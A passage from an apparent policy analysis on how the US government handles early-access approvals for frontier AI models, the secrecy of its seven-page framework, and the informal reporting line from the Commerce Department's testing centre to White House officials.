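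The 28 messages on the list identify "trusted partners" whom the government had cleared for early access to a model. The earliest date from June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began, when Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the government would approve customers one by one. The list doesn't name the laboratories, but "cleared" suggests approval, which fits Altman's memo better than OpenAI's later statement that it had only shared the names. The government also offered the May draft, written before Trump signed the order, as its record of the legal authority for the framework. If nothing better exists, officials have been running the programme without a separate written account of their powers.

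The government has good reasons to protect the partners' names. The names come from developers' confidential customer lists, and a hospital or power company with early access to a strong hacking model would be an obvious target for thieves. Lawyers also give more candid advice when they expect it to stay private.

These reasons are weaker for the seven-page framework. The D.C. Circuit (2025) restated the rule that the government can withhold a document on national security grounds only if it is properly classified, and an official had said in August that this one was not. Perhaps parts of it are. Agencies may also classify a document after someone requests it, but only case by case and under a senior official's direction. The government says it can't separate out any part for release. A judge could test that claim by reading the seven pages in private, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on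 the government's grounds by early November.

The government could publish the procedure and keep the names and thresholds secret. Developers outside the original group would then know whom to notify and what form an objection takes, and Congress could check whether officials followed their own rules.

### The reporting line to the White House

Officials have also made it less clear who is responsible for the government's technical judgements. For a November story, the Associated Press asked about the informal reporting line from CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, according to ABC News. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

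The arrangement may have begun earlier than it appears. In October Reuters, relaying The Information, cited a senior Commerce official who said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who heads the science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The three senior staff due to move to the White House would report to them. If the official is right, Cairncross was helping to manage the government's model testers when he joined the June calls to Anthropic, although Kessler treated the testers' assessments as the Commerce Department's.

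One sensible reason for the change is that a single line of command could spare developers contradictory messages. But if that line is informal, an instruction to drop a finding may leave no trace, which makes it hard to test the critics' fear that political staff will soften findings. The federal car-safety agency, by contrast, publishes its crash-test results, so buyers and manufacturers can challenge them.

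The move also affects which records outsiders can request. Protect Democracy argues that the science and cyber offices are agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which would keep at least some of their files open to request. But the closer the work gets to the president, the more easily the government can claim that a document is a presidential communication, as it already did in October. A developer that receives a test result from the centre should therefore ask which official approved it and whether that person will sign it.
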